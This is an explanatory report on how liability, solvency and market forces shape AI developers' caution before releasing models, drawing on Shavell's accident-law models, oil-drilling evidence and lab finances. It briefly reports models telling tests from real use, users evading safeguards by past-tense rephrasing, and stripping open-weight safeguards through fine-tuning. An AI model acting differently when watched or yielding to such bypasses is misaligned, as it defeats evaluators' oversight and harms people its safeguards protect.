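# How incentives for release caution differ across kinds of AI developer

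## What is the self-interest argument for careful release?

An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models, computer programs that learn from large amounts of data to produce text, images, code or other output. After training a model, the developer decides whether to let other people use it, on what terms, and how thoroughly to check it first. A model can do harm as well as good. For example, a criminal may use it to write fraudulent messages, or a business may rely on faulty code from it. Checks and safeguards reduce such harm, but they cost money and delay the release. Most of them are still voluntary, so how careful developers are depends largely on how much reason they see to be careful.

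According to the self-interest argument, developers will be careful without anyone forcing them, because a harmful release would hurt them too. Release caution means the time and money a developer spends, and the benefits it gives up, to find and reduce harm before a release. It includes deciding not to release at all. Lawmakers need to know which developers the argument applies to, since it may hold for only some of them.

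### How developers release models

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with over 100 expert contributors, describes release options ranging from fully closed to fully open.

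Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through its own website or programming interface. It can monitor how they use the model, cut off those who abuse it, and fix a fault for all users at once. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can run the model on their own machines without sending private data to anyone, and can adapt it to purposes the developer never considered. They can also remove its safeguards, for instance by training it on harmful examples.

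Nobody can undo an open-weight release. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, but copies survive elsewhere and their holders don't have to install a corrected version. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to find mistakes before release, while one that offers hosted access can still limit the damage from a mistake it discovers afterwards.

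### The argument and its conditions

A company can have reason to release products carefully even if it cares only about profit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at the AI company OpenAI, sets out a strong version of this argument. Suppose companies know how safe their products are and customers can find out, either before buying or by seeing what goes wrong. Customers who prefer safe products will then refuse dangerous ones or pay less for them. Selling dangerous products will also damage a company's reputation and invite lawsuits and burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years has reason to count their safety as part of its own interest. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers only as a worst case, since the people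 who run and staff them also care about their effect on the world, and this mostly adds to caution.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* extends the self-interest argument to more advanced AI. Companies that ignore what customers want generally lose out to companies that supply it, and the law constrains them all.

The economics of accidents shows how much depends on whether harm comes back to whoever causes it. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an activity that may cause an accident with losses of 100:

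| | No care | Moderate care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accident | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected loss | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Cost of care | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Total cost to society | 15 | 13 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society. An injurer who must pay for all the harm chooses moderate care, because they face the same total costs of care and harm as society does. If they pay for none of the harm, they take no care, because care is an expense that brings them no benefit.

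Most developers probably bear some of the harm from their releases, but not all of it. Suppose a developer bears a share *s* of the harm. Taking no care then costs it 15*s*, and moderate care costs it 3 + 10*s*, so moderate care is cheaper only if *s* is above 0.6. On these numbers, a developer that expects to bear half of the harm takes no more care than one that expects to bear none. Real developers can adjust their care in finer steps, so care would usually fall more gradually as *s* falls, but developers that bear only part of the harm would still tend to take too little care.

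Shavell writes the social goal as minimising *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm. A self-interested developer would instead minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*qℓ*, where *q* is the chance that anyone traces the harm to the developer and *ℓ* is what the developer then loses. It would release the model whenever the gain from release exceeded that sum. The self-interest argument therefore holds only under four conditions.

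The self-interest argument requires that someone can trace the harm to the developer. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that legal liability gives injurers less reason to be careful when they have a chance of escaping suit. AI developers often have that chance, because one company trains the model, another builds an application on it, a third puts the application to work, and a user types the request. If the weights are open, a stranger may also have altered the model. Askell and colleagues mention the loss of trust in online sources, a harm for which it would be difficult to hold any one company responsible.

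For the argument to hold, the developer must also lose money or reputation from the harm. Limited assets weaken this condition because a developer cannot pay out more than it has. Managers' short tenure also weakens it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that managers who hold their posts for a few years and answer to investors every quarter have little reason to prioritize preventing very rare accidents.

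Careful release is in a developer's interest only if it expects to lose more than it gains by releasing early or with fewer checks. Careful developers pay for testing and research, and may have to limit a product's performance or abandon a profitable product. They may also lose the advantages of being first, such as early access to scarce chips and talent, or customers who find it inconvenient to switch. It is uncertain how large these advantages are in AI. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers do better in many markets because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Where that is true, a developer loses little by delaying release for testing.

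Finally, whoever decides must foresee the harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, listed differences in knowledge between private parties and the authorities among the main considerations in choosing between lawsuits and direct regulation. AI developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but not enough to foresee harm reliably. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that users have got past safeguards by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Overconfidence adds to the problem, because even a ruinous penalty will hardly deter a developer that thinks the chance of harm is near zero. Trout expects a good deal of overconfidence among the founders of young AI companies.

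### Harm to customers and harm to third parties

Whether these conditions hold depends largely on who gets hurt. Trout distinguishes accidents that injure a company's customers from those that injure third parties, who are neither the developer nor its customers. Suppose a business uses an AI coding agent, and the agent introduces a bug that shuts down its main platform. The business knows which product failed, so it can complain, sue, or buy from a competitor next time, and other buyers may hear of the failure. Economists who study product safety therefore expect the market to partly substitute for the law.

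Self-interest only partly encourages careful release. Individual users can look up how often a chatbot invents facts, but Trout doubts that business customers can foresee the consequences of building a model into their operations. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing companies build products on it. Competition generally pushed the companies building products to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the model provider could invest too little because others kept part of the benefit. This result is theoretical, but it concerns the model's developer, whose caution before release is at issue here.

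A developer has far less self-interested reason to prevent harm to third parties than harm to its customers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to create intimate imagery of a person without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm but is not a customer, so they cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere. The user got what they wanted, and might have switched to a competing product if the safeguards had been stricter.

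Bengio and colleagues place this example within a wider account of market failure, in which a company bears only part of the harm its product causes. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. A developer that holds back a model for more testing may also lose market share to a less cautious competitor. Governments face a similar choice when they regard AI as strategically important and suspect that other countries are not taking comparable precautions. Liability law might strengthen the incentive for caution, but how well it applies to AI is uncertain, partly because outsiders rarely see how a developer managed its risks. Bengio and colleagues also write that reputational, legal and commercial constraints currently encourage frontier companies to release models safely, but their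 account implies that these constraints are too weak when the harm falls on others.

Askell and colleagues recount that Microsoft, for example, argued that others could use facial recognition to invade privacy or suppress political speech, and called for regulation that would require companies to invest in safeguards. Without such rules, a company that would prefer to build a safe system may find that safeguards cost more than they return.

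### What a developer can lose and gain

The most a developer can lose from a harmful release is its stake, meaning its present assets plus the future profits or standing it would forfeit. It can lose some of that stake if victims sue under existing law or customers leave. *Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds fines, nervous investors and the need to keep talented staff, and argues that these financial pressures move companies to act far more than ethics does. The post draws a comparison with computer security, which grew into a large industry as breaches became expensive.

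Staff have power over AI companies because the companies' value lies largely in what their employees know. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to resign unless the board stepped down. They were defending their chief executive, not objecting to a release, but the dispute shows how credible a threat to resign can be. Academic and non-profit developers have fewer customers to lose, but they face a similar risk of losing funders.

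One developer's mistake can lead to regulation that hurts the whole industry. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the American nuclear industry faced a public and regulatory backlash that damaged its profits and slowed its growth. Trout argues that an AI disaster could do the same to AI companies. This gives every developer a reason to want the others to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful itself, because a developer that skimps on safety keeps all the savings while its rivals bear part of the backlash.

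The people who decide on a release have a selfish reason to be careful, because a sufficiently large disaster would also injure them. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) gives two reasons why self-interest may not ensure caution, even about the gravest risks. The danger to oneself can be small compared with the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually strongly about humanity's future, and holding back achieves less if others are likely to go ahead. A person who accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a global catastrophe also imposes that chance on billions of others.

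A developer has to weigh these losses against the gains from release. Commercial developers earn revenue, and wide adoption makes their product harder to displace. Researchers gain attention and prestige when others use their work, and governments gain national standing. A developer may also value the public benefits of openness for their own sake. Published weights let researchers with small budgets study models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and let communities adapt them to languages that commercial developers neglect. They also let more people look for flaws. A developer that withholds a model gives up all of these benefits.

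### Caution and closure

Whether a developer's weights are open or closed doesn't by itself show how cautious it is about release. A company may keep its weights closed simply because it sells access to them and a rival with a copy could sell the same service. It may still rush the hosted product out with little testing.

Conversely, a careful developer may release a model openly. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019. Before the release, it trained versions of the models for harmful tasks, as a malicious user might, and reported that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Such tests are a clear case of caution before an open release, although they cannot rule out all later misuse, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain how well safeguards on open models work in practice.

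A developer may keep a model's weights closed and offer hosted access to watch for misuse, to earn revenue, or both. An outsider who sees only that the weights are closed cannot tell whether safety or revenue was the motive. Better evidence of caution is what the developer tested, what it changed as a result, and whether it ever delayed or cancelled a release.

### Five kinds of developer

Stakes and gains differ widely among the organisations that release models. Five kinds cover most of them:

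| Kind | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Well-capitalised frontier company | Trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, with large assets or ready access to capital | Google |
| Young company with little to lose | Has small revenue and few assets, and depends on investors | Imbue, an American startup |
| Academic group | Trains models mainly for research and publication | ETH Zurich and EPFL, the Swiss universities behind the Apertus models |
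| State-linked lab | Has a government that owns, funds or can direct it | The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, developer of the Falcon models |
| Organisation committed to openness | Publishes weights, and often data and code, on principle | The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that develops the OLMo models |

In 2025 Trout put Imbue's annualised revenue below $10 million, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

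Real organisations mix these kinds. The Swiss universities built Apertus with public money and published its weights, data and code, so they share features with both state-linked labs and organisations committed to openness. OpenAI sells hosted access to its best models and gives others away. In 2025 investors valued it at $300 billion, but it was losing billions of dollars a year, and Trout thought it unlikely to have enough cash at hand to meet a sudden $20 billion liability.

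## How does a developer's wealth change the care it takes?

The threat of having to pay damages fully deters only a developer that could pay them. If a court orders a company with $50 million to pay $10 billion, the company hands over what it has and closes, and its victims bear the rest of the loss. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay in full the damages a court might order. A company that can easily pay for a small accident may still be judgment-proof against a large one.

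*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility cannot lose more than its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that it would not build if it had to pay for all the harm, and then spend too little on running it safely. An AI developer makes similar choices when it decides whether to release a model and how much to spend on checking it first.

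### Shavell's model

As before, *x* is spending on care and *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident. *L* is the harm an accident causes, and *y* is the injurer's assets. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* is as small as possible. Each extra dollar of care prevents less expected harm than the one before. At the best level, which economists call efficient, the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

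Under strict liability, an injurer must pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. A risk-neutral injurer, which cares only about its average gain or loss, chooses efficient care if its assets, *y*, are at least as large as the harm, *L*. If *y* is smaller than *L*, the injurer can lose only *y* in an accident, so it chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 just like one that creates a liability of $30,000.

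Shavell proved that under strict liability, injurers take no care if their assets are low enough, and that above that point care rises with assets. The poorest injurers take none because the first dollar spent on care makes an accident only slightly less likely, which saves them less than a dollar in expected payments. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, instead assumed that the first small amount of care is extremely effective, so even very poor injurers take some. A tiny AI developer with almost nothing to lose might therefore still do an afternoon of testing if it removed most of the risk.

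The problem is smaller under the negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they took less than the required level of care. In Shavell's model, that level is the efficient one. An injurer that meets it never has to pay, whereas under strict liability extra care only lowers the chance of having to pay. Injurers therefore have a stronger reason to take full care under negligence, and some do so even when their assets are well below the harm they might cause. Those with very few assets still ignore the standard.

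### A developer facing a $10 billion harm

This example uses invented numbers to show how strong the effect can be, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Suppose a release could cause harm of 10,000 ($10 billion). If the developer spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*) = 0.02*e*^(−*x*/20). The chance is 2% with no care, and each extra million spent cuts the remaining chance by about 5%.

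The total cost to society is the spending on care plus the expected harm, or *x* + 200*e*^(−*x*/20). This is smallest when 10*e*^(−*x*/20) = 1, which gives efficient care of 20 ln 10, or about 46. Spending that much reduces the chance of an accident to 0.2% and the expected harm from 200 to 20. The total cost is then about 66, so the release benefits society only if its gain exceeds 66.

A developer with assets *y* below 10,000 minimises *x* + 0.02*y*·*e*^(−*x*/20). It spends 20 ln(*y*/1,000) on care if its assets exceed 1,000, and nothing otherwise:

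| Developer's assets | Spending on care | Chance of accident | Developer releases if the gain exceeds | Release benefits society if the gain exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2% | 1 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2% | 20 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 14 | 1% | 34 | 114 |
| 5,000 | 32 | 0.4% | 52 | 72 |
| 10,000 or more | 46 | 0.2% | 66 | 66 |

A developer that could pay for only half the harm from an accident spends about 70% of the efficient amount on care, and its model is twice as likely to cause an accident as it would be with efficient care. Halving a developer's assets doubles the chance of an accident that it accepts, as long as it still takes some care. A developer with assets below 1,000 million takes none, because the first million spent on care would lower the chance of an accident by about a tenth of a percentage point, which would reduce its expected loss by less than a million.

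Poor developers also release too readily. A developer with assets of 50 expects to lose only 1 (2% of 50), so it releases the model for any gain above 1. Release would benefit society only if the gain exceeded 66 with efficient care, or 200 with no care, which is the level the developer chooses. If the developer expected to gain 10, it would release a model whose expected harm was 20 times that gain. These figures leave out the benefits to users, which can be substantial. Counting them would justify some releases that look reckless here, but the developer would still ignore nearly all of the harm.

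Under the negligence rule, a developer could spend 46 on full care and never pay damages, and it would do so whenever care and expected payments would otherwise cost it more than 46. A developer with assets of 5,000 faces costs of 52 under strict liability, so the negligence rule would lead it to take full care. Developers would take full care once their assets reached about 3,680, compared with 10,000 under strict liability. A developer with assets of 50 would have to spend nearly everything it owned to avoid an expected loss of 1, so the rule wouldn't change its behaviour.

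As Shavell also notes, injurers who take due care under a negligence rule do not pay for the accidents that still happen, so they engage in the risky activity too often. In the example, a wealthy developer would release for any gain above 46, although release benefits society only if the gain exceeds 66. The rule also relies on courts knowing how much care was due, which they may not know for a new technology.

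### When care uses up the money at stake

Shavell assumed in 1986 that care takes effort but does not reduce the injurer's assets. That assumption fits a driver watching the road better than an AI developer, which has to pay for staff and computing to test a model. The economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that if care costs money, limited assets can make care cheaper.

Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain the objection with a simplified version of Beard's model. Suppose a company has wealth *y*, spends *x* on care, and has a probability *p*(*x*) of causing an accident it could not pay for in full. If an accident happens, each dollar already spent on care is a dollar less for the victims, and the company would have lost that dollar anyway. The expected cost to the company of spending another dollar on care is therefore only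 1 − *p*(*x*) dollars, and the company minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)(*y* − *x*). If accidents are likely enough, this discount can lead the company to spend more than the efficient amount on care, even though it could not pay for the harm.

The discount is tiny for rare disasters. At a 50% chance of an accident, a dollar of care costs the company 50 cents, but at 2% it costs 98 cents. In the example, a developer with assets of 5,000 would spend 32.1 on care instead of 32.2, because paying for care also leaves it with a little less to lose. Trout adds that the discount applies only to care that makes an accident less likely, not to care that limits the damage. Beard's objection therefore matters most for frequent accidents, which are often small enough for a company to pay for in full.

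Miceli and Segerson also considered the cost of going to court. In their model, victims do not sue a company whose assets are smaller than the two sides' combined legal costs, because they would receive nothing. Such a company takes no care, even when care costs money. A very small developer may therefore have even less to fear from the law than one would expect from its few assets alone.

### Future profits

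A developer's stake includes its future profits as well as its present assets. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which the owners of an insolvent firm lose both, whether the firm closes or its creditors take it over. If *y* is the value of the developer's present assets and *V* is the present value of its expected profits, its stake is *y* + *V*. A developer with few assets but excellent prospects may therefore have good reason to be careful.

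Most startups have uncertain prospects, which lowers *V*. Suppose a startup has assets of 50 and a 10% chance of becoming worth 5,000. Ignoring the delay, *V* is 500 and the stake is 550. The stake is 11 times the startup's assets but still below the 1,000 at which care begins in the example, so the startup spends nothing on care and releases the model for any gain above 11. Its chance of success would have to reach about 19% before it spent anything. If an early release raised that chance by one percentage point, the startup would gain 50, compared with the 11 it expects to lose from an accident.

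A company already worth 15,000 may be able to borrow or sell shares to pay damages of 10,000, even if little of its value is in cash. Its owners would then bear the whole harm, so it would spend the efficient 46 on care. If it couldn't raise the money in time, an accident would bankrupt it and its owners would lose all 15,000, so it would spend about 54, more than is efficient. Evans and Gilpatric likewise found that firms can take too much care when liability is the main threat to their survival.

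When the main threat is a lack of profit, however, they found that firms take even less care than Shavell's model predicts, because spending money on care brings bankruptcy closer. Trout cites studies in which firms with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries, though he notes that tight budgets and difficulty raising money could also explain this. The result also depends on the assumption that care never raises profits. Trout considers this reasonable for harm to third parties, but not for harm to customers, who may pay more for a safer product.

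Earnings from a release can also increase what a developer stands to lose. Shavell noted in 2005 that if the gain *g* is money that victims could claim after an accident, the injurer risks losing *g* as well as its existing assets *y*. It then minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)(*y* + *g*), where *x* is spending on care and *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, and will generally take more care. A developer that sells access to its model and keeps the proceeds therefore has more to lose than one whose gain is publicity.

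Even a very wealthy developer will take too little care if the potential harm is large enough. If the harm in the example were $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, efficient care would rise to about $138 million, and the chance of an accident would fall to 0.002%. A company that stood to lose $300 billion would spend about $114 million and accept a chance more than three times as high. It would save $24 million on care but add about $47 million to the expected harm.

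Trout put the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each in 2025, so none of them could have paid $1 trillion from its net assets. Their market values were higher, in the low trillions, because share prices include expected future profits. By that measure, their shareholders could have borne a trillion-dollar loss, but only if investors remained willing to finance a company that had just caused a disaster. Harm of several trillion dollars would have exceeded even the market values.

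### Evidence from hazardous industries

Economists have tested these ideas in industries with a longer record of accidents than AI. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied work that can make people ill many years later. The damages can be very large, but the long delay gives companies time to find ways to avoid paying them. For example, a large company can leave the dangerous work to a small, separate firm with few assets.

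Ringleb and Wiggins used regression to study how several factors related to the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980. Changes to liability rules in the early 1970s had given companies a reason to move hazardous work into separate firms. In a later book chapter, Ringleb and Wiggins link these changes to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries, and suggest that such separation may be a significant problem. This evidence about care is indirect, since the number of small firms does not measure how safely they work. It does suggest that stricter liability can move dangerous work to the firms least able to pay for accidents.

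*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of toxic pollution, only partly supports this account. It compared accidental releases of pollutants across American states and over time, as the extent of polluters' strict liability varied. After allowing for the possibility that pollution also influences which laws states adopt, the study found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms, which are partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

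Large, well-capitalised companies in the American fossil fuel industry have also passed on their liabilities by selling their dirtiest assets to operators that cannot afford the cleanup, according to *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). One of its case studies is Diversified Energy, which owned roughly 68,000 oil and gas wells, more than the next five producers combined, and had a market value of $1.14 billion, or less than $17,000 per well. Regulators then hesitate to enforce the rules, because doing so might push a struggling company into liquidation and leave taxpayers to pay for the cleanup. An AI company could similarly leave its riskiest releases to a smaller partner.

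The most detailed evidence comes from *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), which used a change in Texas law to measure how oil and gas producers behave when bankruptcy protects them less. In June 2001 the state passed a law requiring producers to buy bonds, a form of insurance against damage they could not pay for themselves. Insurers charged more to producers with weak finances or a poor safety record. If small producers had been risking damage they could not pay for, the law should have affected them most.

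About four-fifths of these producers had annual revenue below roughly $1 million in 2010 prices, while the largest took in more than $2 billion. The requirement took effect between March 2002 and February 2003, as each producer renewed its annual licence. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when it would apply to them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of producers that already needed a bond with the output of those that did not yet need one.

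In the year after March 2002, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry, up from 17% the year before and about 10% in each of the three years before that. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7%. Output from the smallest four-fifths fell by about 5%. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

Environmental damage also fell. Among producers that closed, the number of orphan wells per lease, meaning wells left unsealed when their owner went out of business, fell by 76% for the smallest four-fifths. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23% overall. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that violations fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones. Well blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas, fell by 69% per active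 drilling rig.

Something else might have made drilling safer at the same time, so Boomhower also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which made no such change to its law. Relative to Louisiana, blowouts in Texas still fell by 51%, and the findings for closures and orphan wells were similar to the original results. Other changes to the Texas rules in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural. However, the blowout figures cover the whole state, so they don't show whether small producers accounted for the improvement.

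Boomhower's findings fit both parts of Shavell's argument. Some producers with few assets had been operating when they should not have been, and closed once they had to pay for more of the risk. Others probably became more careful, although part of the fall in violations came from the worst offenders leaving. Making an AI developer able to pay for harm might change its behaviour less, because harm from an AI model is harder to foresee and to trace. Everyone knows in advance that a well will need sealing, and the regulator knows who owns it.

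### Which AI companies could pay $20 billion?

In December 2025 Trout asked which AI companies could pay a sudden judgment of $20 billion. This was not an estimate of the harm AI might do. Trout chose it because even companies that combine several very large insurance policies seem unable to get more than about $20 billion of cover. The company figures date from the first half of 2025 or slightly earlier:

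| Company | Yearly revenue | Value to investors | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Hundreds of billions each | Low trillions each | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion in 2024 | $300 billion | Only if investors provided more money |
| Anthropic | About $2 billion | About $60 billion | Probably not, unless investors provided more money |
| xAI | $100 million | $80 billion | More likely than the other startups |
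| Mistral | About $30 million | About $6 billion | Probably not |
| Imbue | Under $10 million | About $1 billion | Probably not |

A startup's value to investors is a poor guide to how much it could pay in damages. Much of that value is in algorithms, reputation and staff knowledge, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Staff can also leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce contracts that forbid it. After a disaster, existing investors might put in more money to save the company or try to sell their shares. Trout expected startups to end up either largely unable to pay damages ("judgment-proof") or fully able to pay them.

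Elon Musk's company xAI looked safer to Trout. If it owned the 200,000 advanced chips in its supercomputer, it had assets worth about $4 billion, and Musk, its backer, was the richest person in the world, with a fortune of about $374 billion. Musk's fortune is less reassuring than it sounds, because shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's damages. He could rescue xAI but would have no general duty to do so.

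OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) had grown to about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. At that rate OpenAI loses $20 billion in less than six months. A $20 billion judgment would now be much smaller relative to its business than in 2025, but OpenAI still has no profits to pay it from, so whether it could pay still depends on its investors.

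Trout concludes that insolvency is not the main reason AI companies take too little care, which reverses his earlier position. A judgment of $20 billion is small compared with the resources of most leading companies. The simple model also counts only present assets, which leaves out much of what the companies' leaders care about, including future profits, privileges a company might lose in bankruptcy, and goals other than money. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He gives more weight to competition among the leading labs, safety research that companies neglect because rivals would share the benefit, the industry's shared reputation, and overconfidence. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in how lawmakers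 treat AI insurance but did not fund the research.

The thought experiment appeals to intuition, and it does not count against a model that includes future profits. If a company's owners already stand to lose $300 billion, holding more of it in cash hardly changes their stake, so the model also predicts little change in behaviour. Trout's conclusion depends on the size of the judgment. The limit on what insurers can cover is a sensible figure to use when deciding whether insurance could help, but it doesn't show that the largest companies could pay for the worst harm they might cause.

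Insolvency remains a serious problem for smaller developers, and Trout expects insurance to help more in their case. Even if Imbue could have turned its entire $1 billion valuation into cash in 2025, it could have paid only a twentieth of a $20 billion judgment. In Shavell's model, it would have had no more reason to prevent a $20 billion harm than a $1 billion one.

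## Do the labs that sell access to frontier models have the most reason for care?

Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Google (Gemini) train models at or near the highest capability of the day and sell hosted access to them. Any of them could lose customers, staff and years of expected profit after a harmful release, so the argument that self-interest makes developers careful should apply to them more than to most. But they also gain more than most from releasing early, and the two motives conflict whenever a finished model is ready for sale.

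Their stakes have grown quickly. In 2025 Trout doubted that Anthropic could pay a sudden judgment of $20 billion without new money from investors. Anthropic could now pay such a judgment in cash. It had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. The share sale in November raised $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

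### Closed weights and launch dates

A lab that makes its money by selling hosted access to a model would keep the weights closed even if it cared nothing about safety, because publishing them would give its product away. As a side effect, it would still be able to monitor for misuse and cut off abusers.

Labs also have both commercial and safety reasons to prevent theft of their models' weights. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and compete with the lab that trained the model. Hosted access carries a milder form of this risk, called distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of the lab's model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 post that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. A lab therefore has a commercial reason to look for suspicious accounts, which also helps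 it find people who misuse the model in other ways.

Launch dates are different, because a finished model earns nothing until customers can use it, and a rival may release a better one in the meantime. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and Mowshowitz considered even that growth disappointing. If all of that growth depended on new models, a launch schedule running six weeks late would leave revenue about 16% lower. This estimate overstates the direct loss, because existing models keep attracting customers, but it leaves out customers who move to a rival and don't come back.

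Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting six weeks costs a lab $3 billion in profit, and that a disaster would destroy its entire stake of $1 trillion. Its owners gain from waiting only if the delay lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. If the disaster would do $5 trillion of harm in total, and the delay costs society the same $3 billion, society gains if the chance falls by more than 0.06 points. If the reduction is between 0.06 and 0.3 points, the lab would launch even with $1 trillion at stake, although society would be better off if it waited.

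### What business customers pay for

Business customers give a lab a direct incentive to make its models safer, because they lose money when a model misbehaves. Tsoy models how much of that incentive reaches the lab. In one example, competing travel agencies use an AI chatbot to deal with customers. When a customer asks about cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, which damages the agency's reputation. The agencies will therefore pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

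In the model, a single lab first decides how much safety training to do. Each of its business customers then bargains with the lab over a fee, decides how much safety training to add using its own data, and finally chooses how much to produce. Accidents cost the customers money but do not directly cost the lab anything. The lab gains from safety only because it can charge more for a safer AI model.

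Tsoy writes a customer's cost per unit of output as *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*. Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost from imperfect safety training, *N* is the effective amount of safety data, and *β* measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. *N* equals *k* + *n*^*ρ*, where *k* is the customer's own data and *n* is the lab's. The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1, so the lab's general-purpose data helps less than data the customer collected for its own task.

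Competition among the lab's customers has opposite effects on their investment in safety. A travel agency with a safer chatbot takes business from the others, which pushes each of them to invest more. But competition also reduces every agency's profits, so each gains less from investing in safety. Adding a customer can lower the total amount of safety training when there are few customers. It raises the total when there are many, because the lab's training benefits all of them and the lab can collect a higher fee from each.

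The lab may still do too little training, because it bargains with each customer separately and receives only part of what that training is worth to them. Under subscription fees, its share equals its bargaining power, *φ*, a number between 0 and 1. If customers would add some training of their own either way, the lab does *φ*^(1/(1−*ρ*)) times the amount that would be best for the industry. When *φ* and *ρ* are both one half, the lab does a quarter of that amount. The customers make up the shortfall, so the finished products are just as safe, but the industry pays more for that safety than necessary. Charging by the amount of text processed instead of by subscription weakens the lab's incentive further.

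Tsoy's main model also has only one lab, while real labs compete. A travel agency that can switch from Claude to Gemini has more bargaining power, and in Tsoy's model a lab with less bargaining power never does more safety training and often does less. Competing labs might instead try to win customers with safer models, which a model with one lab cannot capture. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The model therefore supports the self-interest argument for bad advice or offensive replies, where the customer's reputation is at risk, but not for a criminal's use of an AI model against strangers.

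### Lawsuits and reputation

A lab that sells directly to the public can also face lawsuits over harm to its users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Seven more suits, filed in November 2025, allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings, and that the chatbot contributed to suicides and harmful delusions. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In its answer to the Raine suit that November, it denied having caused his death.

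These suits involve a much shorter chain than the one in Tsoy's model. People use ChatGPT directly from OpenAI, with no travel agency in between, so it is easier to know whom to sue. How much these suits increase a lab's care will depend partly on whether the plaintiffs win and what they win. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he does not think liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is not enough, arguing that the incentives do not line up.

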